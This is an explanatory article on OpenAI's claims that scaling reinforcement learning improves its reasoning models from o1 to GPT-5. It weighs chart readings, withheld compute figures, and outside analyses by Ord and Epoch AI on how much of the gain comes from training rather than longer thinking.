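# OpenAI's claims that more reinforcement learning makes its reasoning models better

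## What did OpenAI claim about o1 in September 2024?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that "the performance of o1 consistently improves with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training process makes rewarded attempts more likely. Compute is the amount of calculation the computers perform. The announcement also reported that o1 improves when it spends longer on each question, which OpenAI called test-time compute. The evidence was two small charts, one for each kind of compute.

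The claim mattered because developers had until then relied mostly on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and pretraining was getting more expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By contrast, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown noted in *RL for LLMs* (2026), a Stanford lecture. When o1 came out, Brown wrote in a thread that OpenAI was "no longer bottlenecked by pretraining" (reproduced in *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a forum post from the time). CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expected developers to combine massive up-front spending on training with heavy, continuous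 spending on answering questions.

Researchers had seen hints that such a trade was possible. Irpan (2024), in *Late o1 Thoughts*, recalled Andy Jones's older study of the board game Hex, in which 15 times more test-time compute could replace ten times more training compute at the same playing strength. This was a favorable trade because choosing a single move takes far less compute than a whole training run. Irpan suspected that the trade would be several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) worse on problems messier than board games, but thought test-time compute was so much smaller than training compute that the experiment was worthwhile.

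### How o1 differs from earlier models

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text and often answer a question, but it has little practice at working through a hard one. Three of o1's developers, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), illustrated this in their October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* with a problem that Parascandolo had given GPT-3 in 2021. It asked how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold, given 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon at 7 kilograms each. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the correct total of 322.

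This kind of working is called a chain of thought. The compute an answer takes depends mostly on the chain's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Prompting alone produced short, unreliable chains, and pretraining could not easily supply better ones because people seldom write down their inner monologue. OpenAI therefore used RL to let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

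In RL for reasoning, the model writes a chain of thought and a final answer to a problem, usually many times over. A grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable. The cycle then repeats with new problems. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program against tests. OpenAI did not describe in the announcement how it graded o1's attempts, but it said the training taught o1 to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approach when one was failing.

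A developer uses RL compute once, to train the model before release. The model then uses test-time compute every time it answers, and the amount grows with the length of the chain of thought.

### The paired charts

Both charts plot pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong US high school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt. The left chart shows train-time compute and the right chart shows test-time compute. Each chart has a handful of points close to a rising straight line. OpenAI's caption describes the improvement as smooth in both cases.

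Neither chart has numbers on its horizontal axis, but Ord worked out from the tick marks that both axes cover almost exactly a hundredfold range. A version that OpenAI published in 2025, with relative figures on the axis, confirmed this. By his reading, accuracy in the left chart rises from about 33% to about 66% over that range. The line in the right chart is steeper.

A straight line on such a chart has a simple formula:

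accuracy = a + b × log10(compute)

Here a is the accuracy at one unit of compute, and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. If the first point on the left chart is one unit of compute, a is 33. A hundredfold increase adds 33 points, so b is 16.5. These values give the following compute requirements for successive ten-point gains.

| AIME accuracy | RL compute (first point = 1) | Added since the previous row |
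|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | |
| 43% | 4 | 3 |
| 53% | 16 | 12 |
| 63% | 66 | 50 |

Each row is ten points better than the last and requires about four times the total compute. Another ten points, to 73%, would take about 266 units, which is beyond the right-hand edge of the chart. Progress looks steady because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each fourfold increase takes up the same width.

Ord had made this point in January 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He argued that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis makes the result look better than it is, since compute must grow exponentially to keep gains constant. He called the returns disappointing. Most readers know logarithmic charts from cases such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line understates exponential growth. When asked whether the quality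 of o1's reasoning rises linearly with the time it spends, El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI replied "not quite linear" and pointed to the logarithmic axis.

The shape is also less unusual than the word "disappointing" may suggest. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, describes OpenAI's curves as fairly similar to the classic log-linear trends of pretraining. Developers had found those gains worth paying for through several generations of models. How expensive a tenfold increase is depends on the starting budget, which a chart without numbers doesn't show.

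The formula also cannot hold everywhere, because accuracy stops at 100%. The straight stretch must be the middle of an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. In the Forethought essay, Ord compared o1's results with those of *Large Language Monkeys*, a study in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the best attempt. Those curves also look straight between roughly 20% and 80%, so a straight line is weak evidence that a method is clever. Ord guessed that o1 did better than such brute force, but he thought OpenAI's published figures did little to show it.

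### The AIME scores

OpenAI also reported o1's scores on the 2024 AIME. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74%, or 11.1 of the 15 problems. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000. That last score, 13.9 problems, would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its leading model without reasoning training. The announcement's text gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 questions, while the appendix table lists 9.3% for one sample and 13.4% for a majority vote. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy, which is less than half a question and does not affect the comparison with o1. The appendix also covers o1-preview, the early version available to users on the day of the announcement.

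| Model | One sample | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The two columns are easy to mix up. In their talk, El-Kishky and colleagues described a jump from about 13% to 83%, which matches the majority-vote column, while the charts show single-attempt scores.

Voting over 64 sampled answers raised GPT-4o's score by four points, so repeated sampling of this kind explains only a small part of o1's lead. But the gap between the two models does not measure the effect of RL alone, because o1 also wrote much longer answers. OpenAI gave no token counts that would allow a comparison at equal length.

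The difference between o1-preview and o1, both reasoning models, looks closer to what the left chart shows. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1-preview had a rating of 1258 and o1 had 1673. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, attributes the increase to further training. OpenAI then continued RL from o1 on programming problems, and the resulting model reached 1807, ahead of 93% of human competitors. These results are consistent with the claim that more RL helps, but they don't test it cleanly, because the last step changed the kind of problem as well as the amount of training, and OpenAI did not say how much compute any of the steps took.

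OpenAI also did not publish a chart like the left one for any other subject. As late as November 2025, Ord knew of no OpenAI curve for training compute on any benchmark other than the AIME. When asked about test-time compute, El-Kishky and colleagues said that they saw the same improvement in all reasoning tasks, but the curve they had shown was for mathematics. The benefits of reasoning training were also limited. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks.

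### What the left chart measures

Before o1, "training compute" usually meant pretraining compute, and some readers interpreted the left chart that way. The day after the announcement, Romero (2024) wrote in *OpenAI o1* that the growth in the left chart "represents the old pre-training paradigm" and that the right chart represented the new one. On this reading, OpenAI had discovered only one new way to use compute, at test time, and the left chart showed a familiar one.

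OpenAI's announcement uses "train-time compute" to mean reinforcement learning, not pretraining. The term appears in brackets directly after "more reinforcement learning", and the next sentence contrasts the constraints on scaling "this approach" with those of pretraining. That contrast would make no sense if half the approach were pretraining. Romero quotes the sentence containing the term in full later in the same article, but doesn't return to the chart.

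OpenAI's later statements explicitly link better performance to more RL. In the October talk, El-Kishky and colleagues compared scaling compute in RL to scaling it in pretraining. They said that OpenAI could go beyond pretraining, keep training with RL and see "pretty consistent performance improvement". In February 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* presented a pair of results on competition mathematics. Their caption includes the phrase "additional RL training", and the text beside it refers to "reinforcement learning (RL) compute".

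Another, practical argument is one that Epoch AI made about a similar chart, which OpenAI showed in April 2025 for o1's successor, o3. If the axis were total training compute, the points on the left would be versions of o1 whose pretraining had stopped a small fraction of the way through. OpenAI would have had little reason to build such models, and they would probably have scored very poorly on the AIME. The scores fit far better with a fully pretrained base model given increasing amounts of RL.

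With the left chart, OpenAI was therefore making a claim about RL that was new to the public. It is unclear whether the chart's points are successive snapshots of one training run or the results of separate runs. The title refers to accuracy "during training", which suggests snapshots.

### What OpenAI withheld

The announcement contains no absolute compute figure for either chart. A reader can learn that RL compute grew a hundredfold, but not how much compute OpenAI started or ended with. Epoch AI had to use other companies' models to estimate o1's RL budget even roughly. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, noted in *OpenAI o1 Results* that OpenAI had shared no efficiency numbers, even though accuracy had begun to depend on how much compute a user was willing to use.

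OpenAI did not publish the RL algorithm, describing it only as large-scale and highly data-efficient. Outsiders had to guess how o1 works, and *o1 a technical primer*, written for the Alignment Forum, weighs four hypotheses. At the October talk, an audience member asked whether better training data could account for the improvement. El-Kishky and colleagues answered that the same data would not have worked without the new algorithm, but they showed no experiment to support this.

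OpenAI also did not disclose the model's size or identify its base model. Irpan reported that many people believed o1 was GPT-4o with further training, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If that is right, GPT-4o's score is a rough baseline for measuring the gains from RL. If not, some of the gap between the two models' scores may come from a better base model.

The most important omission for the RL claim is how much test-time compute o1 used in the left chart. To show what RL contributes, every point should be measured with the same amount, but OpenAI does not give the setting in the chart, the caption or the surrounding text. In the evaluations section, after the charts, OpenAI says that o1 ran at its maximal test-time compute unless otherwise specified, which may or may not cover the left chart. Ord reads that chart's highest point as near 66%, about eight percentage points below the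 74% that OpenAI reported for o1 under the general rule. The plotted points could come from a lower test-time compute setting, or from snapshots taken before training ended.

Even a stated maximum on test-time compute would not show whether o1 used the same amount throughout training, since a model can learn to use more of what it is allowed. If o1's chains of thought grew longer as training went on, part of the rise in the left chart came from test-time compute. If their length stayed the same, RL produced the rise without using more compute per answer.

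## What did OpenAI and its researchers say about RL from o3 onwards?

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to scaling up RL further. He said the models were still "just" large language models, but trained with the kind of RL that DeepMind had used for its Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo had the clear goal of winning the game and improved over countless simulated matches.

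On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, o3 solved about 25%, while earlier models typically solved 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the benchmark, had thought such a score was at least a year away.

Outsiders could not tell from the December results how much of the gain came from RL, because o3 also used a lot of test-time compute in some tests. ARC Prize, for example, ran o3 on its puzzles with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. McAleese's statement is best read as an insider's explanation of the gain. He was in a position to know how much RL each model had received, but outsiders had no figures to check his claim against.

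### Programming contests

In February 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gave more detail, comparing o3 with o1-ioi. OpenAI had built o1-ioi, the version of o1 with extra RL on programming problems, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Engineers also designed a procedure by hand for choosing among its answers. At the IOI, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced identical outputs on test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs.

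OpenAI evaluated an early checkpoint of o3, meaning a version saved partway through development, without any such procedure. The table gives the Codeforces ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
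| o3, early checkpoint | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI credits further RL training for the rise from o1-ioi's 2214 to o3's 2724. That 510-point difference understates how much the model itself improved, because 407 points of o1-ioi's score came from the selection procedure. Without that procedure, o1-ioi scored 1807, which is 917 points below o3.

One reason is that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI reports that this strategy emerged during RL without anyone designing it.

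o3 also did better than o1-ioi on IOI problems, scoring 395.64 points to o1-ioi's 213 when each was limited to the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get. The gold medal threshold was about 360. OpenAI concludes from this that "large-scale RL training alone" can achieve state-of-the-art performance in coding and reasoning. Here "alone" means that o3 succeeded without hand-built strategies for the contest, but it still used a great deal of test-time compute. OpenAI sampled 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most compute. In the paper's conclusion, OpenAI credits RL compute "coupled with enhanced test-time compute".

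The paper also has results from more ordinary software work, where the gains varied. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, a gain that OpenAI links to additional RL compute. o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI says o3 had "significantly greater compute resources" in training but doesn't specify the stage. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-based coding tasks, o1 scored only 3 points higher than o1-preview, though its Codeforces rating was 415 points higher.

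### The tenfold increase

In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, published on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that more compute improved performance in RL, as it had in pretraining. OpenAI had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by "an additional order of magnitude" and still saw clear gains.

"Training compute" in this sentence almost certainly means RL compute, because OpenAI begins the sentence by saying it retraced the path of scaling "this time in RL". But OpenAI had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning, and it does not say how much of the gains came from each. Its conclusion, that the models keep improving "the more they're allowed to think", is only about inference-time reasoning. OpenAI's next sentence, which compares o3 with o1 at equal latency and cost, is more relevant to what training contributed.

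The common claim that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 is based on this passage and on a chart OpenAI showed about 19 minutes into the launch video. The chart plots AIME scores against compute for successive versions of o1 and o3, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not explain the chart, so Epoch AI had to work out what kind of compute the axis shows.

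Its argument, which also applies to o1's chart, is that models with unfinished pretraining would score very poorly. The first version of o1 on the launch chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored around 25%, about twice as high as the fully pretrained GPT-4o. That would be very unlikely if the axis showed total compute. The argument is strong, though Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for reasoning models.

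A factor of ten also doesn't show how much compute o1's RL used. Epoch AI made a rough comparison with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored similarly to o1 on benchmarks. Epoch estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would cost roughly $1 million, or about 20% of the pretraining cost. If o1 had used the same amount, o3 would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶.

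This is only a guess at the scale, since o1 may have been larger or less efficiently trained. Good scores don't show how much compute went into RL either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning performed impressively with an RL stage of less than 10²⁰ operations, but it had first been trained on examples of reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

If RL compute was still small, OpenAI could quickly repeat the tenfold increase a few times, but Epoch AI expected this pace to end soon. If RL compute grew tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold per year.

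### Other changes between o1 and o3

Besides changing the amount of RL between the two models, OpenAI trained o3 through RL to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, and to judge when they would help. Epoch AI says that improvements in data or algorithms, rather than more compute, may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models up to then.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave a similarly mixed account in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that a new technique such as reasoning often has an "overhang" of easy improvements in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, citing the progress from o1-preview to o3 as an example. If he is right, spending ten times as much on o1's original recipe would not necessarily have produced o3.

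Some evidence suggests that o3's lead over o1 did not come from a better base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), outside analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, state in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They use this history to argue that major gains in capability are coming from more RL compute. If they are right about the base model, better pretraining cannot explain o3's lead, but changes in data, tools and algorithms still could.

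### Dan Roberts's forecast

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in May 2025, the researcher Dan Roberts described where OpenAI wanted to take RL. Sequoia posted the video as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), and Roger's Note has a full Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?*.

Roberts began with o1's pair of charts. He said the left one showed something familiar to everyone who trains AI models, and the right one, where accuracy rises with thinking time, was the exciting one. Later he returned to the left chart, explained that the training it showed was RL, and said his main message was that OpenAI wanted to scale up RL.

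Roberts illustrated this with bars that divided each model's training compute into pretraining and RL. GPT-4o's bar was all pretraining, o1's included some RL, and o3's perhaps a little more. A future model would have a lot of RL, and in a more distant one RL would dominate. He told the audience that the bars were schematic, though right in direction, so they don't show o3's actual proportions.

In a well-known image in the field, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared machine learning to a cake in which RL was only the cherry on top. Roberts reversed the image, proposing to keep the cake about the same size and crush it with a giant cherry. He meant that RL could come to dominate without any cut in pretraining.

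SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, published the following month, reproduced the slide with the caption "Where the labs want to go". It also reported that AI companies were generally still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. The slide therefore supports a claim about OpenAI's intentions in 2025.

Roberts also said that RL training and test-time compute required rethinking what it means to scale up compute, and that OpenAI needed a new science of scaling to go with its larger compute budgets. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers had used much smaller experiments to predict the final model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, very accurately. An upward trend on a chart gives a reason to expect that more RL will help, but it doesn't predict the size of the improvement as well as those experiments did for pretraining.

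The talk's title comes from a separate forecast. Roberts cited a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, and put the current length at about an hour. Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity, and getting from one hour to eight years takes about 16 doublings, or a little over nine years. Roberts expected a model capable of such a discovery by then, though he joked about the danger of making predictions in AI. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and does not include RL compute, so it is not evidence for the RL claim.

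### GPT-5 and later models

The AIME was becoming less useful for showing further gains. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 competition, although OpenAI cautioned against comparing such results with those of models without tools. OpenAI would need a harder test to chart the effect of another tenfold increase in RL. Three months after the release of GPT-5, Ord said he knew of no such OpenAI curve for another benchmark.

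Public discussion of RL at OpenAI had also moved on from the quantity of compute. Josh McGrath, who worked on the later training stages of models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, gave an interview in December 2025. According to the description of the episode, Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), the real innovation is in data quality, trustworthy reward signals and token efficiency (getting more from each token the model writes).

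In 2026 Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI, discussed the company's GPT-5.5 model. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the host's introduction describes RL as moving from mathematics and coding competitions into "messy, real-world work". Such a change in the training problems makes RL compute harder to compare across models, because ten times more RL on competition mathematics would probably affect an AIME score quite differently from ten times more on office tasks.

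### Noam Brown on thinking time

Noam Brown, who worked on poker programs before joining OpenAI, has spoken about reasoning models more often than most of his colleagues and has consistently emphasized test-time compute. Soon after o1's launch, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he called thinking time a "different dimension for scaling that is so far pretty untapped" and took this to mean that the ceiling for AI was higher than many people had appreciated.

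In the interview, the researchers described RL mainly as the way to make a model think productively. Akkaya said that OpenAI used RL to train o1 to think. Brown recalled that the team had wondered how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try other approaches, and that these abilities developed almost by themselves once the model could think for longer. He said that RL can be "quite powerful when it's combined with these other elements", meaning large-scale pretraining in particular. He also said that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer, and that some questions hardly benefit, such as what the capital of Bhutan is, which someone who doesn't know won't work out in two years of thinking.

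By June 2025, Brown was pointing to steady progress from o1-preview to o1 to o3, and he expected it to continue. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that reasoning depends on pretraining. Trying reasoning on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have achieved almost nothing, he said, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He concluded that pretraining and reasoning are not "two independent paradigms", though he said he had not made the measurements needed to define the relationship clearly. His remark doesn't address whether RL and test-time compute help independently of each other.

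Brown named two practical limits to longer thinking in the same interview. It costs more, and it slows research, because an experiment in which the model thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to run. He also said that the models were becoming more efficient and could do more with the same amount of test-time compute, a point he considered very underappreciated. This is the closest he comes to saying that training helps even when models don't think for longer. But the greater efficiency could come from more RL, better data or a better base model, and Brown did not say how much each contributed.

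Model launches typically include a grid with one score per model and benchmark. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that the grid for GPT-5.5 had led people to doubt that it was much better than GPT-5.4, since some scores differed by only a few percentage points. But he said that GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at maximum settings, and that GPT-5.5 was substantially better when he compared the two at equal thinking time.

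Brown argued that the usual reply, letting each model think until its score stops rising, no longer works because that point is now too far away to reach. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens. Slides from his Stanford lecture show how quickly working times have grown, from seconds for o1 to minutes for o3 and days or weeks for later systems.

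Brown's proposed remedy is to fix a budget or to plot the score against test-time compute. His *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* recommends such curves for safety evaluations too, because a model that seems harmless on a small budget may be dangerous on a large one. He doesn't expect unlimited thinking to solve everything. Recent models made his own algorithms about a thousand times faster, but when he asked them to invent a better poker algorithm than the published ones, they failed even with a lot of time.

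Brown's recommendation would also help to test OpenAI's claim about RL. A curve for a single model shows only the effect of thinking time. Curves for several checkpoints from the same RL run would let readers compare them at equal test-time compute, which o1's left chart does not clearly do. This comparison matters for models like R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model discussed in the Stanford lecture. Its accuracy and response length increased together during RL, according to *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's student notes on the lecture.

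## Does RL help by itself, or by making longer thinking useful?

R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together, so its training curve alone can't show whether RL made the model reason better or only for longer. The same doubt applies to o1's left chart. Whether RL helps "independently" of test-time compute also depends on what "independently" means.

RL could help separately from longer thinking in three senses. In the weakest, a developer can vary RL compute and test-time compute separately. In a stronger sense, RL raises accuracy when test-time compute stays fixed. In the strongest, RL lets a model solve problems that the earlier model would not have solved with any amount of thinking. The third can be true without the second. For example, if RL helped only with very long chains of thought, the model would solve new problems, but its short answers would not improve.

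It is easiest to show that test-time compute can be varied separately from RL training. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The trained model was the same at both settings, so the 12-point gain came from test-time compute.

A developer can also continue RL with the same cap on answer length, but training can still change how much the model thinks within that cap. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones.

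### How longer thinking enters a training curve

DeepSeek published a curve of response length during training alongside its accuracy curve, which OpenAI did not do for o1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rises from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, while its average response grows steadily longer. DeepSeek measured length on the training problems, so the curves don't show exactly how many tokens R1-Zero used to reach each AIME score.

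DeepSeek did not reward length. It rewarded correct final answers and a required format. For each problem the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely. If the correct attempts tend to be longer, perhaps because they include a check of the working, the model learns to write longer answers.

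At step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that step, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit. That gain in accuracy clearly depended on longer answers, though it doesn't show how much of the earlier gain did.

The joint increase also occurred outside DeepSeek. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance and response length rose together when RL started from the open model Qwen2.5-32B.

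But longer responses don't always improve accuracy. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers directly rewarded small models that process images for giving longer responses. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy barely changed. In other runs in the same project, accuracy improved even though responses became shorter early in training and stayed short. RL can therefore improve accuracy somewhat without making responses longer, although the paper describes those short responses as trivial and does not count the improvement as better reasoning.

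### o3 against o1 at equal cost

OpenAI increased both RL compute and thinking time about tenfold between o1 and o3, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the models' headline scores. Its best evidence that training helps at a fixed budget is that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at equal latency and cost. OpenAI also plotted scores against cost. On the 2025 AIME, o3's cost-performance frontier (the best score available at each cost) "strictly improves" over o1's. This would be hard to explain if o3 were just o1 with more time to think.

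Even at equal cost, however, o3 could write a longer chain of thought if OpenAI could run it more cheaply per token. The comparison also includes the effects of every other change OpenAI made, such as training with tools.

A better base model may also explain some of o3's lead at equal cost. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the base, which would rule this out. But in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg call it "very possible" that OpenAI built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. If it did, some of the lead came from pretraining.

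The best-known comparison of the two models, on ARC Prize's puzzles, is weaker evidence. In the Forethought essay, Ord warned that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same inference cost. Even the smaller o3 run used more than ten times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the larger one used more than a thousand times as much. Ord thought o3 probably did better for its cost, but that the published data points could not establish this. He saw a clearer improvement between the early and full versions of o1, with the full version costing roughly a third as much at a given score.

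That comparison also used a different o3 from the one OpenAI later released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7% and 87.5% for a version now called o3-preview, which OpenAI had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was tuned for chat and products, was not directly trained on the puzzles, and had less test-time compute available.

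The released model's 41% and 53% are therefore the fairer figures to compare with o1's scores, which run from 25% to 32% in Ord's chart. They still suggest a real improvement, but reasoning settings with the same name don't necessarily have equal budgets. The newer generation also compares well on cost. According to The Decoder, the small model o4-mini scored 21% at about five cents per task, while o1-pro cost roughly eleven dollars per task for a comparable result. Some of this roughly 200-fold difference presumably reflects o4-mini's smaller size.

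### Splitting the gain from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7

A cleaner estimate requires a reasoning model, the model it was trained from, and the number of tokens each one used. This information isn't public for OpenAI's models, so in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used two Anthropic models. One was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can answer with different amounts of thinking. The other was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Sonnet 3.6, which Ord assumed was the base model for Sonnet 3.7.

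Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens on three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME). He drew a line through the scores for each benchmark, and Sonnet 3.6 was a single point slightly below that line. The vertical gap between the point and the line is what RL added at the same answer length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

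| Benchmark | RL at fixed length | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

RL helped at a fixed answer length on all three benchmarks, but most of the gain needed longer answers, up to 30 times as long on MATH level 5. The Mock AIME figure is probably too extreme, because Sonnet 3.6's score is close to zero, where a straight line fits badly. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead and found that RL at a fixed length still contributed substantially less than longer answers did.

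If Sonnet 3.7 started from a base model better than Sonnet 3.6, part of the small gain at fixed length came from that base. Ord points out that this would strengthen his conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the split depends on the order of the steps. Ord first adds RL at Sonnet 3.6's own answer length, then lets the trained model think for longer. One could instead make Sonnet 3.6 think 30 times as long and then add RL. If the extra length did nothing for the untrained model, this order would attribute all 34 points on MATH level 5 to RL. Ord had no measurements of Sonnet 3.6 at that length, so he can't rule this out.

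In OpenAI's o1 results, GPT-4o gained only four points on the AIME from a vote over 64 answers, which hints that models without reasoning training use extra compute poorly. Voting uses compute differently from one long chain of thought, but the result still makes it unlikely that Sonnet 3.6 could have gained the full 28 points from longer thinking alone. Those points are better understood as a joint product of RL and longer thinking. Ord accepts that RL teaches the model to use long chains productively, but he is concerned that users must pay for them every time.

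Ho and Berg had used the same pair of models and found a roughly even split between training and thinking. They used a different measure, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. Their central estimate for Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking was around 10, with a range of 1 to 100. They compared this with the gain for Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking turned off, and attributed the difference to test-time compute. If a tenfold gain were split evenly, training and thinking would each contribute a factor of about 3.2.

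Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the half credited to training includes some of the effect of longer thinking. Ord's method corrects for this. His percentages and Epoch AI's use different units, and neither set applies directly to o1 or o3.

Ord considers it even more important to know what another tenfold increase in RL does to a model that already reasons. He expects it to move the line up or to the left, but public releases mix RL with every other improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Later models do more with the same amount of thinking, but nobody outside OpenAI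 can say how much of this comes from RL. Epoch AI notes that developers can also train models to reason more concisely, and that scaling RL does not seem to fit more reasoning steps into the computation of a single token.

### Problems that more thinking does not solve

One reply to Ord is that comparing gains at a given budget misses the main reason for doing RL. Accuracy eventually levels off as a model thinks for longer, and RL may raise the level at which this happens. In the Forethought essay, Ord himself called a higher plateau a substantial improvement, and gave the example of one approach that levels off at 40% and another at 80%. No amount of extra thinking would get the weaker model to 60%.

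Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible, including many of the tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a task AI can complete. It also agrees with Ord that RL does this largely by helping models use longer outputs well, since harder tasks often need more steps. On this view, models need RL to do the hardest tasks, but they still have to produce long outputs to complete them.

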